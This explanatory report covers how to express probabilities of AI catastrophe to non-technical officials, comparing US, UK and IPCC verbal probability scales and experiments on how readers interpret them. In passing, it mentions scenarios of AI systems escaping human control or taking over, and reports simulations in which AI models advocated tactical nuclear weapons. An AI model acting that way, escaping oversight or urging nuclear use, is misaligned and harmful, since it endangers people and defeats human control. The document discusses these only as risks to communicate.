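# Expressing probabilities and uncertainty about AI risk to non-technical officials

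## What a probability statement about AI risk contains

A probability statement about AI risk gives the chance that artificial intelligence will cause some harm. The speaker may use a number, such as "10%", or a verbal probability, which is a word or phrase such as "unlikely" or "a remote chance". The harms range from online fraud, which happens every day, to human extinction. People who worry about the most extreme harms mostly fear that someone will use AI to make a weapon, such as an engineered virus, or that AI systems will escape human control. Researchers informally call their own probability of the worst outcomes P(doom), though its definition varies from speaker to speaker.

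In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on keeping AI systems to their makers' intentions, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He was replying to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic and whose post resigning from Anthropic drew nearly 160 million views. Hubinger said Coxon was right to worry. In *‘Really scary’* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026), Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, would not call the figure unreasonable but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". In the same article, Mark Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, did not know where the figure came from and suspected that Hubinger had picked it for effect.

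### Who receives these statements, and what for

The officials who must act on such a figure are ministers and legislators, the staff who brief them, regulators, and security officials. Few have technical training. Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) described a broader reaction in Congress than earlier warnings from company staff had drawn, including from lawmakers who seldom take part in debates on AI. Senator Bernie Sanders called a private briefing for senators of both parties, with Hinton among the speakers (Stan, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, 2026). Regulators receive risk claims more routinely. A 2025 California law, SB 53, requires large AI developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, by default every three months (AGORA, *California SB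 53 September 2025*, 2025).

Officials first use a probability to rank risks, because they have little time and every risk has its advocates. When the Anthropic warnings arrived, the House of Representatives had four working days left before the November election, and the Speaker planned to give floor time to a bill on data centers, according to Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*. The senior Democrat on one committee told Solender that it would be "a waste" for the committee's staff to study AI in depth if a special committee could do it instead. The same lawmaker said that people who make extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. A high probability can therefore move a risk down an official's list as well as up.

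A probability also helps an official justify a cost. In the simplest method, the official multiplies the probability of a loss by its size and compares the result with the price of preventing it. By this method, removing a 5% chance of losing $1 billion is worth up to $50 million. The official must then defend the decision in public, where someone will ask where the 5% came from. A minister who based a policy on Hubinger's figure would face stronger doubt about it than Daley expressed.

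### What one sentence leaves open

The sentence "there is a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe" contains a point estimate, meaning a single number without a range. An official cannot use it until someone specifies what outcome counts as a catastrophe, by what date it would happen, what policies are assumed, who made the estimate, and what evidence supports it.

"Catastrophe" is the least precise word in the statement. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that an advanced AI model will contribute materially, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also take one of three forms, such as expert-level help with a chemical or biological weapon. Hubinger was talking about the death of all humans, some eight billion people. A 5% chance of that is a different problem from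 a 5% chance of the catastrophe SB 53 describes, and the $50 million sum above applies only to something near the latter.

Even a single speaker can give several figures. In a 2023 podcast interview, Paul Christiano, who once led a safety team at OpenAI, gave up to "a 50-50 chance of doom" and a 10 to 20% chance of an AI takeover in which many or most humans die. Fortune (2023) quoted both figures. The headline of TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* included only the 50%. An official who saw the headline would reasonably have taken "doom" to mean mass death, but Christiano's figure for that was much lower.

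A word like "could" can change which event a probability refers to. Hubinger wrote that AI "could kill all humans" and then gave the percentage. CBS News kept the "could" in its headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, while McGreevy (2026) dropped it in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*. Read literally, the CBS version might refer only to the probability that AI becomes able to kill everyone, which must be at least as high as the probability that it does.

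The next missing detail is the date. Coxon's warning referred to the end of the decade. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic employee, wrote of "the next few years", and Hubinger's ten years run to 2036. If the danger were the same every year, 5% over ten years would mean about 0.5% a year, whereas 5% by 2100 would mean about 0.07%. Without a date, the official cannot tell whether the risk concerns the current government or one two generations from now.

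A probability statement also contains assumptions about policy. A conditional estimate gives the probability of an outcome if some stated thing happens, such as "20% if governments pass no new rules". An unconditional estimate covers all scenarios, weighting each by its probability, such as "5%, all things considered". Christiano's 50-50 was conditional because it assumed that AI systems will reach human level and applied to the period shortly afterwards. Hubinger attached no such condition to the ten-year figure. Lists of P(doom) figures tend to put the two side by side, although they are probabilities of different things. An unconditional 5% may be low because the forecaster expects governments to act, and a minister who cites it as a reason not to act makes that expectation less likely to come true.

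Hubinger wrote "I personally think", so the estimate was one employee's, not the company's. Other figures combine several people's probabilities into one, and the method of aggregation can change the result a great deal. If five experts say 1%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 41%, their mean is 10% and their median, the middle answer, is 2%. A briefing could accurately give either figure as the experts' estimate.

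The last part of a probability statement is the evidence behind it. A 5% might come from counting past events, a statistical model, tests on existing AI systems, a chain of argument, or a guess made during an interview, and the number looks the same in every case. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022), a review of research on how people express uncertainty, notes that even an unbiased number can look more scientific and exact than it deserves to. An official could work with a longer version, such as: "[Named researcher] at [named company] estimates a 5% probability that an AI system kills more than half of humanity by the end of 2036 if governments add nothing to the rules now in force. The estimate rests on argument and laboratory tests because there are no past cases to count." The official can then question, check or reject each part separately.

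### Probability as a degree of belief

A 5% probability of an AI catastrophe is a subjective probability, a measure of how strongly someone believes that the catastrophe will occur. We can estimate the probability of a dice roll by throwing the dice many times and counting the results, but an AI catastrophe has never happened, so there are no cases to count. A person who gives 5% thinks the catastrophe is about as likely as drawing the one red ball from a bag of twenty balls.

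The Cambridge statistician David Spiegelhalter argues in Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn't Exist* that nearly all the probabilities people use are judgments of this kind. We can measure how many degrees a temperature forecast was off by, but no instrument can measure the "true" chance of rain, because it either rains or it doesn't. Spiegelhalter therefore speaks of "your" probability rather than "the" probability. Some judgments are still better than others; a man who is 99.9% certain that he can fly off his roof, for example, is a bad judge of probabilities, because he would fall.

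The usual test of such judgments is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If a forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 70% of the days for which they give a 70% chance of rain. Teigen reports that intuitive numerical probabilities tend to be poorly calibrated and overconfident. The test also needs many forecasts. If someone gives a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2036 and none occurs, that outcome fits the 5%, but it fits 0.1% slightly better and does not rule out 30%.

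A probability can express randomness in the event itself, as with a coin in the air, or epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. In Spiegelhalter's example, someone flips a coin, looks at it and covers it. Everyone else still puts the chance of heads at 50%, although the result is already fixed. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for policymakers from a research center at Georgetown University, illustrates both kinds of uncertainty with a single die. You have seen three of its faces, one with a star and two blank, but you do not know what is on the other three. The roll is random, while your uncertainty about the hidden faces is epistemic. Lohn argues that the uncertainty in AI risk is mostly epistemic.

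More study cannot improve a forecast of a fair die roll, but it can reduce uncertainty that comes from missing information. An official who is told that a 5% estimate reflects ignorance can ask what research would reduce that ignorance. The official should also expect the estimate to change, perhaps by a lot, as results come in, so a move from 5% to 15% in a year would not necessarily mean that anyone had made a mistake.

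Likelihood and confidence also need separating. Likelihood is how probable an outcome is, and confidence is how good the evidence and reasoning behind that judgment are. Someone might give 50% for heads on a coin they have inspected, and 50% for each side in a match between two teams they have never heard of. The likelihood is the same, but confidence is high for the coin and low for the match. Everyday English blurs this, because "I'm fairly confident" often just means "I think it's likely". Intelligence agencies and climate scientists have official vocabularies partly to keep the two apart. In AI, people usually give only the percentage, so an official who hears 5% can't tell how easily new evidence would change it.

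### Three kinds of AI claim

How much officials can rely on a probability depends heavily on what it is about. They encounter three kinds of claim about AI, sometimes in the same briefing.

Some probability statements about AI risk concern harms that already happen and are recorded, especially fraud and cyberattacks. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index, which counted 149 documented AI incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which draws on incident records from the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, rates the evidence on cyberattacks and fraud as strong. With enough records, an analyst can work out a base rate, which is how often a given type of event has occurred among comparable cases, much as an insurer does for house fires.

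*The Watchtower Imperative* calls the recorded counts severe underestimates, because companies have commercial reasons to keep quiet and the law requires reports only above high thresholds. A count is also not a probability. A minister can't tell from the figure of 362 incidents how likely a given bank is to lose money next year, because an analyst would also need the number of banks exposed to estimate that. These are ordinary statistical problems, though, and better reporting would ease them.

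Some probability statements forecast what AI systems will soon be able to do. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster who now runs a small research group, told a Senate subcommittee on September 30, 2026 that there was about a 50% chance that AI companies would automate the whole process of AI research by the end of 2028 (*Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, 2026). Kokotajlo described this number as a guess, and no table of past cases yields it. But the deadline is close, people will be able to see roughly whether the forecast came true, and a forecaster who makes many such predictions builds up a record that others can check for calibration. The 50% is the probability of a capability. The chance that this capability would lead to a disaster requires a further estimate, which may be far lower or far more disputed.

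The third kind of claim concerns catastrophe without precedent, such as AI systems taking control from humans or killing most of them. Such an event has no base rate, most obviously because it has never occurred. This does not mean its probability is near zero, because decades without an AI takeover provide little evidence about the risk from systems more capable than any that existed then.

Analysts can look for comparable cases, but the answer then depends on which cases they choose. Lohn describes a study in which people worried about AI pointed to more intelligent species driving less intelligent ones to extinction, while skeptics pointed to how slowly sweeping changes usually come. The two groups' probabilities differed by a factor of 250. Counting events can't settle which comparison is right. Past cyberattacks offer some guide to smaller catastrophes, such as an AI-run attack that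 does a billion dollars of damage, so a "catastrophe" in the Californian sense may have something like a base rate, while extinction has none.

Laboratory results help in estimating the probability of real events, but less directly than their percentages suggest. Lohn cites one analysis in which AI models advocated the use of tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulations. This is a measured frequency, but only of behavior in simulated crises. Using it to estimate the probability of nuclear war also requires judging how real crises unfold and how far leaders would defer to an AI system's advice, which the simulations don't show. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment written for governments, similarly finds that the evidence is still insufficient to determine reliably whether and how the capabilities of today's systems would develop into a risk of loss of control.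 It lists the lack of "uncertainty estimation" among the main gaps.

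## The official scales of probability words in intelligence and climate science

Intelligence analysts and climate scientists, who were advising governments about uncertain dangers long before AI became one, now use probability scales, which are published lists that match each permitted probability word or phrase to a numerical range. In a British intelligence assessment, for example, an "unlikely" attack has a probability of roughly 25 to 35%. Some officials who receive warnings about AI also read such documents, so they may apply the same definitions to the words in those warnings.

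### The "serious possibility" of 1951

In March 1951 the US intelligence agencies jointly assessed for the government whether the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia. They concluded that an attack that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent sat on the Board of National Estimates, the group of senior analysts who had worked on the text. He recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a few days after it appeared, the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked him what odds the board had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. The official was startled, because he and his colleagues had thought the phrase meant much lower odds.

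Kent then asked the other board members what they had meant. One had meant about 20%, another 80%, and the rest something in between. They had all approved the phrase without noticing that they disagreed about the danger. This was the twenty-ninth estimate in the series, and Kent wondered how many of the others contained phrases that board members had understood just as differently.

Kent sorted intelligence statements by how much anyone could know. In his example, a photograph shows an airfield, which is a fact. The only aircraft on it are military, so it is almost certainly a military airfield, a judgment that is perhaps 90% certain. Whether the other country will lengthen the runway is much harder to judge, because its government may not have decided yet. Most claims about a future AI catastrophe are of this last kind.

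With Max Foster, a lawyer on the board, Kent tried to fix the meaning of the words. They began with 11 phrases and gave each its own odds, then saw that the evidence could never support such fine distinctions and that readers would miss them anyway. Their second attempt started from the numbers and had five bands:

- "almost certain": 93%, give or take about 6 points
- "probable": 75%, give or take about 12
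- "chances about even": 50%, give or take about 10
- "probably not": 30%, give or take about 10
- "almost certainly not": 7%, give or take about 5

Kent assigned no probability range to "possible". He wanted analysts to keep it for important matters that were neither certain nor impossible and whose odds nobody could estimate, so that readers would know to make contingency plans. Under that rule, analysts should not write "serious possibility" or "distinct possibility", because the adjective implies odds that the writer has not worked out.

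Many colleagues disliked the idea. Kent called them "poets", as opposed to "mathematicians" like himself, and admitted that he meant it as mild disapproval. One of them replied that Kent was giving language a bogus precision, and that phrases such as "may well" convey something useful. The poets' best argument was that many readers are poets too, and will miss the exact meaning however carefully the writer chooses the word. Kent agreed, and said he deplored it. A survey in the same issue of the journal, Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* (1964), found that analysts and policy officers broadly agreed on what "likely" and "probable" meant but not on "possible", which gave both sides some support.

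The scale was also hard to enforce. Nobody on the drafting staff was going to tell the director of the CIA that a phrase he had written was against the rules. Other specialists had their own scales, and interpreters of aerial photographs used "possible" for what Kent called "probable". Kent gave up on printing the chart in every estimate and settled for pestering his colleagues about it.

### From Kent's chart to official rules

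The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which serves the US military, did print the chart inside the cover of its estimates, under a general who had once worked for Kent. In January 1976 it also began a trial of percentages, which *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) describes. Two of the agency's leaders thought that if weather forecasters could use numbers, intelligence analysts could too. In the trial, analysts gave a percentage for the probability of each judgment and a letter from A to C for their confidence in the sources. The agency then surveyed 750 readers, of whom 128 (17%) replied. Most of those who replied liked the percentages but few liked the letters, so DIA kept only the percentages. Because so few readers replied, the results may mostly reflect those who were already interested in the question. The percentages lasted at least until August 1977 and probably about two years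 longer.

The present US rules came out of a failure. In October 2002 the agencies produced an estimate of Iraq's weapons programs that turned out to be badly wrong, and that attached confidence levels to its judgments without explaining them. A 2019 paper from the National Intelligence University, a US government institution, traces what followed. In 2004 Congress required reviewers to check whether intelligence reports express uncertainty properly. A 2007 order, Intelligence Community Directive 203, turned this into a standard for every agency but did not define the confidence levels. Senior readers complained that they could not follow statements that mixed confidence with probability. The 2015 version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), tells analysts to keep the two in separate sentences and lists the probability words they may use. (ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence,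 which oversees the agencies.)

Britain's scale belongs to the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), a post the government created in 2005. The holder leads a profession of more than 1,700 analysts, according to the Joint Intelligence Organisation, where the post is based. The public has seen the scale's terms in Twitter updates on the war in Ukraine from Defence Intelligence, the defence ministry's intelligence staff, which explained them in *Communicating probability*.

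Climate scientists developed their scale separately. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research for governments, first issued guidance on uncertainty for its third assessment, around 2000. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out its current rules. The IPCC used the same ranges in its 2021 report on the physical science of climate change, which is summarized in *Summary for Policymakers* (Allan, Arias and colleagues).

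### The three scales compared

The British scale, the Probability Yardstick, appears here as it does in PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). The US directive offers two sets of words for the same ranges, and the table gives both.

| US Directive 203 | UK Probability Yardstick | IPCC likelihood scale |
|---|---|---|
| almost certain / nearly certain: 95–99% | almost certain: about 95% to under 100% | virtually certain: 99–100% |
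| very likely / highly probable: 80–95% | highly likely: about 80–90% | very likely: 90–100% |
| likely / probable: 55–80% | likely or probable: about 55–75% | likely: 66–100% |
| roughly even chance / roughly even odds: 45–55% | realistic possibility: about 40% to under 50% | about as likely as not: 33–66% |
| unlikely / improbable: 20–45% | unlikely: about 25–35% | unlikely: 0–33% |
| very unlikely / highly improbable: 5–20% | highly unlikely: about 10–20% | very unlikely: 0–10% |
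| almost no chance / remote: 1–5% | remote chance: above 0% to about 5% | exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% |

IPCC authors may also write "extremely likely" (95–100%), "more likely than not" (above 50%) and "extremely unlikely" (0–5%).

The US bands cover every probability from 1% to 99%, but neighboring bands share endpoints. A 5% chance of catastrophe falls in both "almost no chance" and "very unlikely", so two analysts who agree on the number could correctly choose different terms.

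The British bands have gaps between them, so an analyst who thinks an event has a 22% chance must decide whether that is closer to "highly unlikely" or to "unlikely". Most of the limits are approximate, though, and the gaps are small. The oddest gap is in the middle, where "realistic possibility" stops just below 50% and "likely" starts at about 55%. The scale therefore has no term for an even chance, such as Daniel Kokotajlo's 50% forecast about automated AI research. Kent would have objected to "realistic possibility" because "possibility" was the one word he wanted used without an adjective.

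The IPCC's probability ranges nest inside one another. "Likely" means at least 66%, so anything "very likely" is also "likely". "Unlikely" means 0–33%, so an IPCC author who uses the word has, strictly, only said that the probability is no higher than a third. A careful reader will assume that the author would have used a stronger term if the evidence had allowed it. A US analyst who writes "unlikely" also rules out probabilities below 20%. Mastrandrea and colleagues describe the IPCC's boundaries as "fuzzy" and recommend giving the probability range itself, such as 90–95%, when authors know enough to do so.

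The same word can therefore mean different things in different documents. A 60% chance is "likely" to an American or British intelligence analyst, while an IPCC author would call it "about as likely as not" or "more likely than not". Someone who uses these words about AI without naming a scale leaves the official to guess which one applies, if any does.

A scale also covers only one part of a probability statement. PHIA's *Common Analytical Standards* (2025) call for a judgment that could be proved wrong by events, with a hypothesis, a verbal probability and a timeframe. "An AI catastrophe is highly unlikely" uses an approved phrase but fails this test, because it gives no timeframe and does not define the catastrophe.

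PHIA's reason for using words, even though each stands for a range of numbers, is that most intelligence judgments do not come from quantitative data, so a figure such as 55% would make them look more precise than they are. This concern applies at least as much to AI. But a word does not show where in its range the analyst's estimate lies, and the range can be wide. On the US scale, "unlikely" covers 20% to 45%.

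### Likelihood and confidence

All three systems ask writers to state likelihood separately from confidence.

Under the US directive, analysts may base their confidence on the logic and evidence behind a judgment, including the quantity and quality of the sources, and on how well they understand the topic. They must not put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. The directive still does not define the difference between high and low confidence. The paper from the National Intelligence University found that agencies used different criteria and that most reports seemed to default to "moderate". It also questioned whether confidence and likelihood are as separate as the rule assumes. In its example of two invented countries, an analyst could sensibly have moderate confidence that "Sylvania probably will invade Freedonia tomorrow", but not low confidence that "Sylvania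 almost certainly will invade", because weak evidence cannot justify near certainty.

The same reasoning applies at the bottom of the scale. If someone tells a minister that there is almost no chance of an AI takeover but that they have low confidence in this, the minister should ask how weak evidence led to such a low probability. For some events, a very low base rate justifies a low probability even when analysts know little else. An AI takeover has no base rate, so the speaker would need some other argument.

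British analysts use a standard evaluation tool to choose a rating of high, moderate or low. According to PHIA, the tool covers the information available, the rigor of the analysis, and how complex and changeable the situation is. A short statement accompanies the rating and explains where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where possible, what would reduce it. The third criterion matters especially for AI. A judgment about what AI systems can do may rest on good tests and careful analysis but still deserve a lower rating because new models could soon make it outdated.

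The IPCC has the most explicit rule. Authors first rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency. They then rate the agreement as low, medium or high. Confidence has five levels, from "very low" to "very high", and rises as evidence and agreement increase. The two ratings do not fix the level exactly, so authors use some judgment. If the evidence is robust and agreement is high, they give either a confidence level or a probability. If only one of the two is at its highest, they do so where they can. If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, they report only those two ratings.

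Mastrandrea and colleagues add that authors should give a likelihood for an event only when their confidence is high or very high, and that they can then leave out the confidence level. "Likely" on its own in an IPCC report should therefore mean the evidence is good. Authors do not always follow this guidance. Allan and colleagues write that rainfall over land has "likely" increased since 1950 and add "medium confidence" in the same sentence, a combination US analysts are not allowed to use. *Confident, likely, or both*, a study of later IPCC reports, notes criticism that the differences between the evidence, confidence and likelihood terms remain unclear.

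Under the guidance, authors also should not write "about as likely as not" when they do not know how likely an outcome is, as with the match between two unfamiliar teams.

### AI probabilities on the scales

Published estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe include 0.38%, Evan Hubinger's "more than 10%", and 25%. The table gives the closest term on each scale for 0.38%, 10% and 25%. Where more than one IPCC term fits, the table uses the one with the narrowest range.

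| Probability | US | UK | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | no term; the nearest is "almost no chance" or "remote" | "remote chance" | "exceptionally unlikely" |
| 10% | "very unlikely" or "highly improbable" | "highly unlikely" | "very unlikely" |
| 25% | "unlikely" or "improbable" | "unlikely" | "unlikely" |

A 25% chance of human extinction is "unlikely" on all three scales. That is correct by the definitions, but a minister who reads the word probably won't understand that the chance is one in four. Kent noted in 1964 that a 30% chance of something important is highly significant, and that calling it "improbable" would probably sound more dismissive than the writer intended. To avoid this, he explained in a note to readers that if analysts thought it "unlikely" that Castro would try to shoot down an American spy plane, they meant there was about a 25% chance that he would. Someone briefing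 a minister on AI can do the same and write "unlikely, by which we mean about one chance in four".

It also helps to state the chance of the opposite outcome. Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest giving both, because people react more strongly to a 10% chance of dying than to a 90% chance of surviving. With probability words, the effect may be reversed. If the chance of extinction is 25%, the chance of survival is 75%, which all three scales call "likely". "Humanity will likely survive" and "human extinction is unlikely" describe the same probability, but I think the first sounds far more alarming.

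Hubinger's figure of "more than 10%" has no upper limit, so no single US or British term covers it. On the IPCC scale, 10% is the top of "very unlikely", and the next term up is "unlikely". An official would have to ask Hubinger how much more than 10% he meant before translating the figure into an approved phrase.

### Risks below the lowest term

The scales are too coarse at the low end to convey the 0.38% figure precisely. The lowest US band starts at 1%, so the directive has no term for anything smaller, and an analyst limited to its vocabulary can only pick the bottom phrase. The British "remote chance" covers everything from just above zero to about 5%, and the IPCC's "exceptionally unlikely" covers everything up to 1%. None of the three scales has separate terms for one in a hundred and one in a million.

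A briefing that used only the approved words would describe a 1% chance and a one-in-a-million chance in the same way. For most intelligence questions this does little harm. A minister would probably turn to something else whether the chance of a border clash was 1% or 0.01%. The difference matters when the possible loss is enormous. Multiplying probability by loss gives an expected 80 million deaths for a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people, and 8,000 for a one-in-a-million chance. Those two results could justify very different amounts of spending.

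Governments distinguish such small probabilities elsewhere. According to a document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), a risk generally qualified for Britain's National Security Risk Assessment only if there was evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of it occurring in the next year. That threshold is 5,000 times smaller than the top of "remote chance". A 0.38% risk of AI extinction, if spread evenly over the rest of this century, would be about 1 in 20,000 a year, five times the threshold. A probability that an intelligence assessment would call "remote" can therefore be large enough for the government's list of serious risks.

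*Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, an article in The Cipher Brief by a former US analyst, proposes replacing the directive's seven categories with four. The analyst reports that only a tiny share of the thousands of assessments they wrote or edited used the directive's framework. Four categories might well suit forecasts of elections and peace talks, where few people can tell 50% from 55%. They would make the scale less useful for AI catastrophe, because the analyst treats "unlikely" as meaning below 30%, which would cover 0.38%, 10% and 25%.

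*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite approach, recommending broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of exact probabilities for new or rare AI harms. It adapts a method that engineers use for nuclear plants and spacecraft, in which assessors trace the chains of events that could lead to an accident and estimate how likely each chain is. If each band covered a factor of ten, 0.38% would fall between 0.1% and 1%, several bands above one in a million. But 25% and 90% would share a band, so a scale for AI would also need narrower bands for high probabilities. Assessors also have little basis for judging whether the probability of an AI takeover is closer to one in a thousand or one in a hundred thousand.

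### Judgments that do not belong on a scale

The IPCC's rules would probably not allow its authors to place a probability of AI extinction on its scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found the evidence on loss of control insufficient, and Lohn described two groups whose probabilities differed by a factor of 250. On the IPCC's grid, that is limited evidence and low agreement, for which authors give neither a likelihood nor a confidence level. The rules accept a formal survey of experts as a source of probabilities, so the existing AI surveys are an acceptable kind of evidence, but authors must also have high confidence in the result.

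Climate scientists face a similar problem with abrupt changes that nobody has observed in modern times, such as a collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation, the currents that carry warm water north. Allan and colleagues call it "very likely" that the circulation will weaken this century. They give no probability for an abrupt collapse, only "medium confidence" that it will not happen before 2100. They add that if the circulation did collapse, it would very likely cause sudden shifts in regional weather and rainfall. An assessment of AI could follow this pattern, with one judgment on whether AI systems will escape human control and another on what would happen if they did.

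The same summary says that other extreme outcomes, such as a sea level rise approaching two meters by 2100, "cannot be ruled out". It calls such dangers "low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes", which a footnote defines as outcomes whose probability is low "or not well known". An official who hears AI catastrophe described as a low-likelihood, high-impact risk will naturally conclude that someone has found the likelihood to be low, but a speaker using the IPCC's definition may only mean that the likelihood is not well known.

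"Cannot be ruled out" means roughly what Kent meant by "possible". He warned that the word would lose its effect if analysts used it for too many trivial dangers, and he knew that readers would press for more. In practice, his colleagues could not write that something was impossible to estimate, because the reader would ask what they were paid for or threaten to ask someone who knew less. Sometimes they listed conditions without giving odds, and sometimes they gave numbers but called them planning assumptions instead of estimates. In one case they had to produce tables showing how another country might divide nuclear material among weapons that did not yet exist. In case someone separated the tables from the text, they overprinted them in red with a warning not to use them without the accompanying cautions. An official who receives a table of AI probabilities could likewise ask for the assumptions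 to be printed on the same page.

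## Experiments on how readers understand probability words and numbers

A probability scale works only if readers understand each word as the writer intended. Psychologists test this by showing people a sentence and asking what probability they think the writer meant. Most participants were members of the public, not officials, and they read about climate change, wars, floods and investments, not AI. The broad patterns recur across topics and countries, so they probably hold for statements about AI too, but the exact percentages vary too much between studies to apply to AI.

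### Words with and without numbers

*Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) describes an experiment in which 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report, each with a highlighted phrase such as "very likely". The volunteers moved a slider to the probability they thought the IPCC meant, then marked the lowest and highest values that would also fit. One group saw only the sentences, and another could open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time. A third group saw the IPCC's numerical range beside each phrase, and a fourth saw a narrower range.

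| Phrase | IPCC definition at the time | Median reading without numbers in the sentence | Median reading with numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| very likely | above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| likely | above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| unlikely | below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| very unlikely | below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without numbers, the volunteers' median reading of "very unlikely" was the same as for "unlikely", and more than three times the IPCC's upper limit for "very unlikely". A quarter of the volunteers thought "very likely" meant less than 70%. Putting numbers in the sentence cut the share of readings outside the IPCC's definitions from 53% to 41%, while access to the table helped only a little. Age, sex and attitudes to climate change made no consistent difference.

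Volunteers who saw the narrower ranges also gave narrower ranges themselves, about 11 percentage points wide for "very likely" instead of 23. A writer who can estimate a probability more precisely than the scale's range allows can therefore print a narrower range and expect readers to use it.

Budescu and colleagues warn that readers may disagree about what event a sentence describes, as well as what its probability word means. One sentence in their study described "a large abrupt transition" in ocean circulation as very unlikely, and readers could differ over what counts as large or abrupt. Readers of statements about AI could likewise disagree about what counts as a "catastrophe".

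The same three researchers and a new colleague later repeated the test with 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) reports that 27% of readings matched the IPCC's meaning when the sentence contained only words, and 40% when it also contained numbers. The words-only readers had a link to the definitions but clicked on it only about one time in eight. Wintle and colleagues suspect that most readings missed the intended range even with numbers partly because the IPCC's ranges overlap, and a reader who sees "likely (>66%)" may not realize that the range extends to 100%.

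They therefore ran a similar test with the US intelligence scale, whose bands do not nest inside one another. Their 924 participants, just over half of them in Australia, read eight statements from real US intelligence reports. They saw the probability words alone, with a link to the scale, with a pop-up definition, or followed by the range in brackets. The researchers measured how far each reader's range overlapped with the official one. If the scale defines "very unlikely" as 5–20% and a reader answers 1–15%, the two ranges share 10 of the 19 percentage points they span together, an overlap of 53%.

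The average overlap was 32% for words alone, 39% with the link, 40% with the pop-up and 66% with brackets. Only about half of the people who had a link or a pop-up used it, and even among those who did, the overlap was just 44% for the link and 49% for the pop-up. A probability scale in an annex will therefore do little to help a minister who reads only the summary of an AI briefing.

A 2021 experiment tested whether probability words help readers who are also given numbers. About 1,200 people in Canada and the United States read NATO's scale of probability phrases, in which "likely" means 60–90% and "unlikely" means 10–40%. They then read an invented intelligence forecast about whether half of a group of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive or, in another version, die. Among readers who had seen the full scale, 40% of best estimates fell inside NATO's range when the forecast used only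 a word, compared with 69% when it used the range, with or without the word.

The researchers concluded that organizations could drop the words and give only numbers. They also noted that a range in brackets can mislead. If a briefing calls an AI takeover "unlikely (20–45%)", the range only defines "unlikely", but a reader may think the analyst has estimated the probability of a takeover at 20–45%. A range without a word avoids this confusion because it can only refer to the probability of the event.

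### The pull towards the middle

In most of these studies, readers took the extreme phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the writer meant. An official who reads that AI-assisted fraud will "very likely" grow and that an AI takeover is "very unlikely" may therefore see less difference between the two probabilities than the writer intended.

Part of the pull toward the middle comes from people who answer 50% because they do not know. In the 2021 experiment, 11% of those who saw only a word answered about 50% and gave no range around it, compared with 0.3% of those who saw numbers. For some of these people, a word like "unlikely" may not mean any particular number. When the researchers removed everyone who had answered about 50%, the median readings of "likely" and "unlikely" moved into NATO's ranges. The remaining word-only readers still gave less extreme answers than those who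 saw only numbers, perhaps because people start from the middle of a scale and do not move far enough.

The size of the effect varies widely. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) combines several studies and puts "unlikely" at about 20%, "very unlikely" at 12% and "very likely" at 85%. Wintle and colleagues found that "unlikely" averaged 29% in the intelligence statements and 22% when the phrase stood alone, both near the bottom of the US band. They cite an earlier climate study by Budescu's team in which the average was 44%. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, got 48% for "unlikely" in a forecast about a share price, and the median in the 2021 experiment was close to 50%. Those last two studies recruited people through the same commercial survey company, so their results may reflect its panel as much as the word.

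An average also hides the spread between readers. *Words or Numbers?* (2025), an experiment that compared IPCC phrases with exact percentages, cautions that one typical translation may not represent a group whose members read the phrase so differently. If half of a committee takes "unlikely" to mean 10% and the other half takes it to mean 40%, the average of 25% doesn't match any member's reading.

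### Building a scale from readers' own usage

Officials could also change the scale to fit the readers. Wintle and colleagues describe a method that Ho and colleagues developed with a small group of Canadian intelligence analysts and checked with a small British group. In the simpler version, researchers collect each person's best estimate of the number each phrase means, then plot a curve for each phrase showing how often people chose each number. They set the boundary between two neighboring phrases where the curves cross, because people are equally likely to use either phrase there.

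The other version also uses each person's lowest and highest values. Suppose someone takes "unlikely" to mean 20%, but would accept anything from 10% to 40%. For that person, 20% scores 1, 10% and 40% score 0, and 30% scores 0.5. The researchers average these scores over everyone and again put the boundary where two curves cross.

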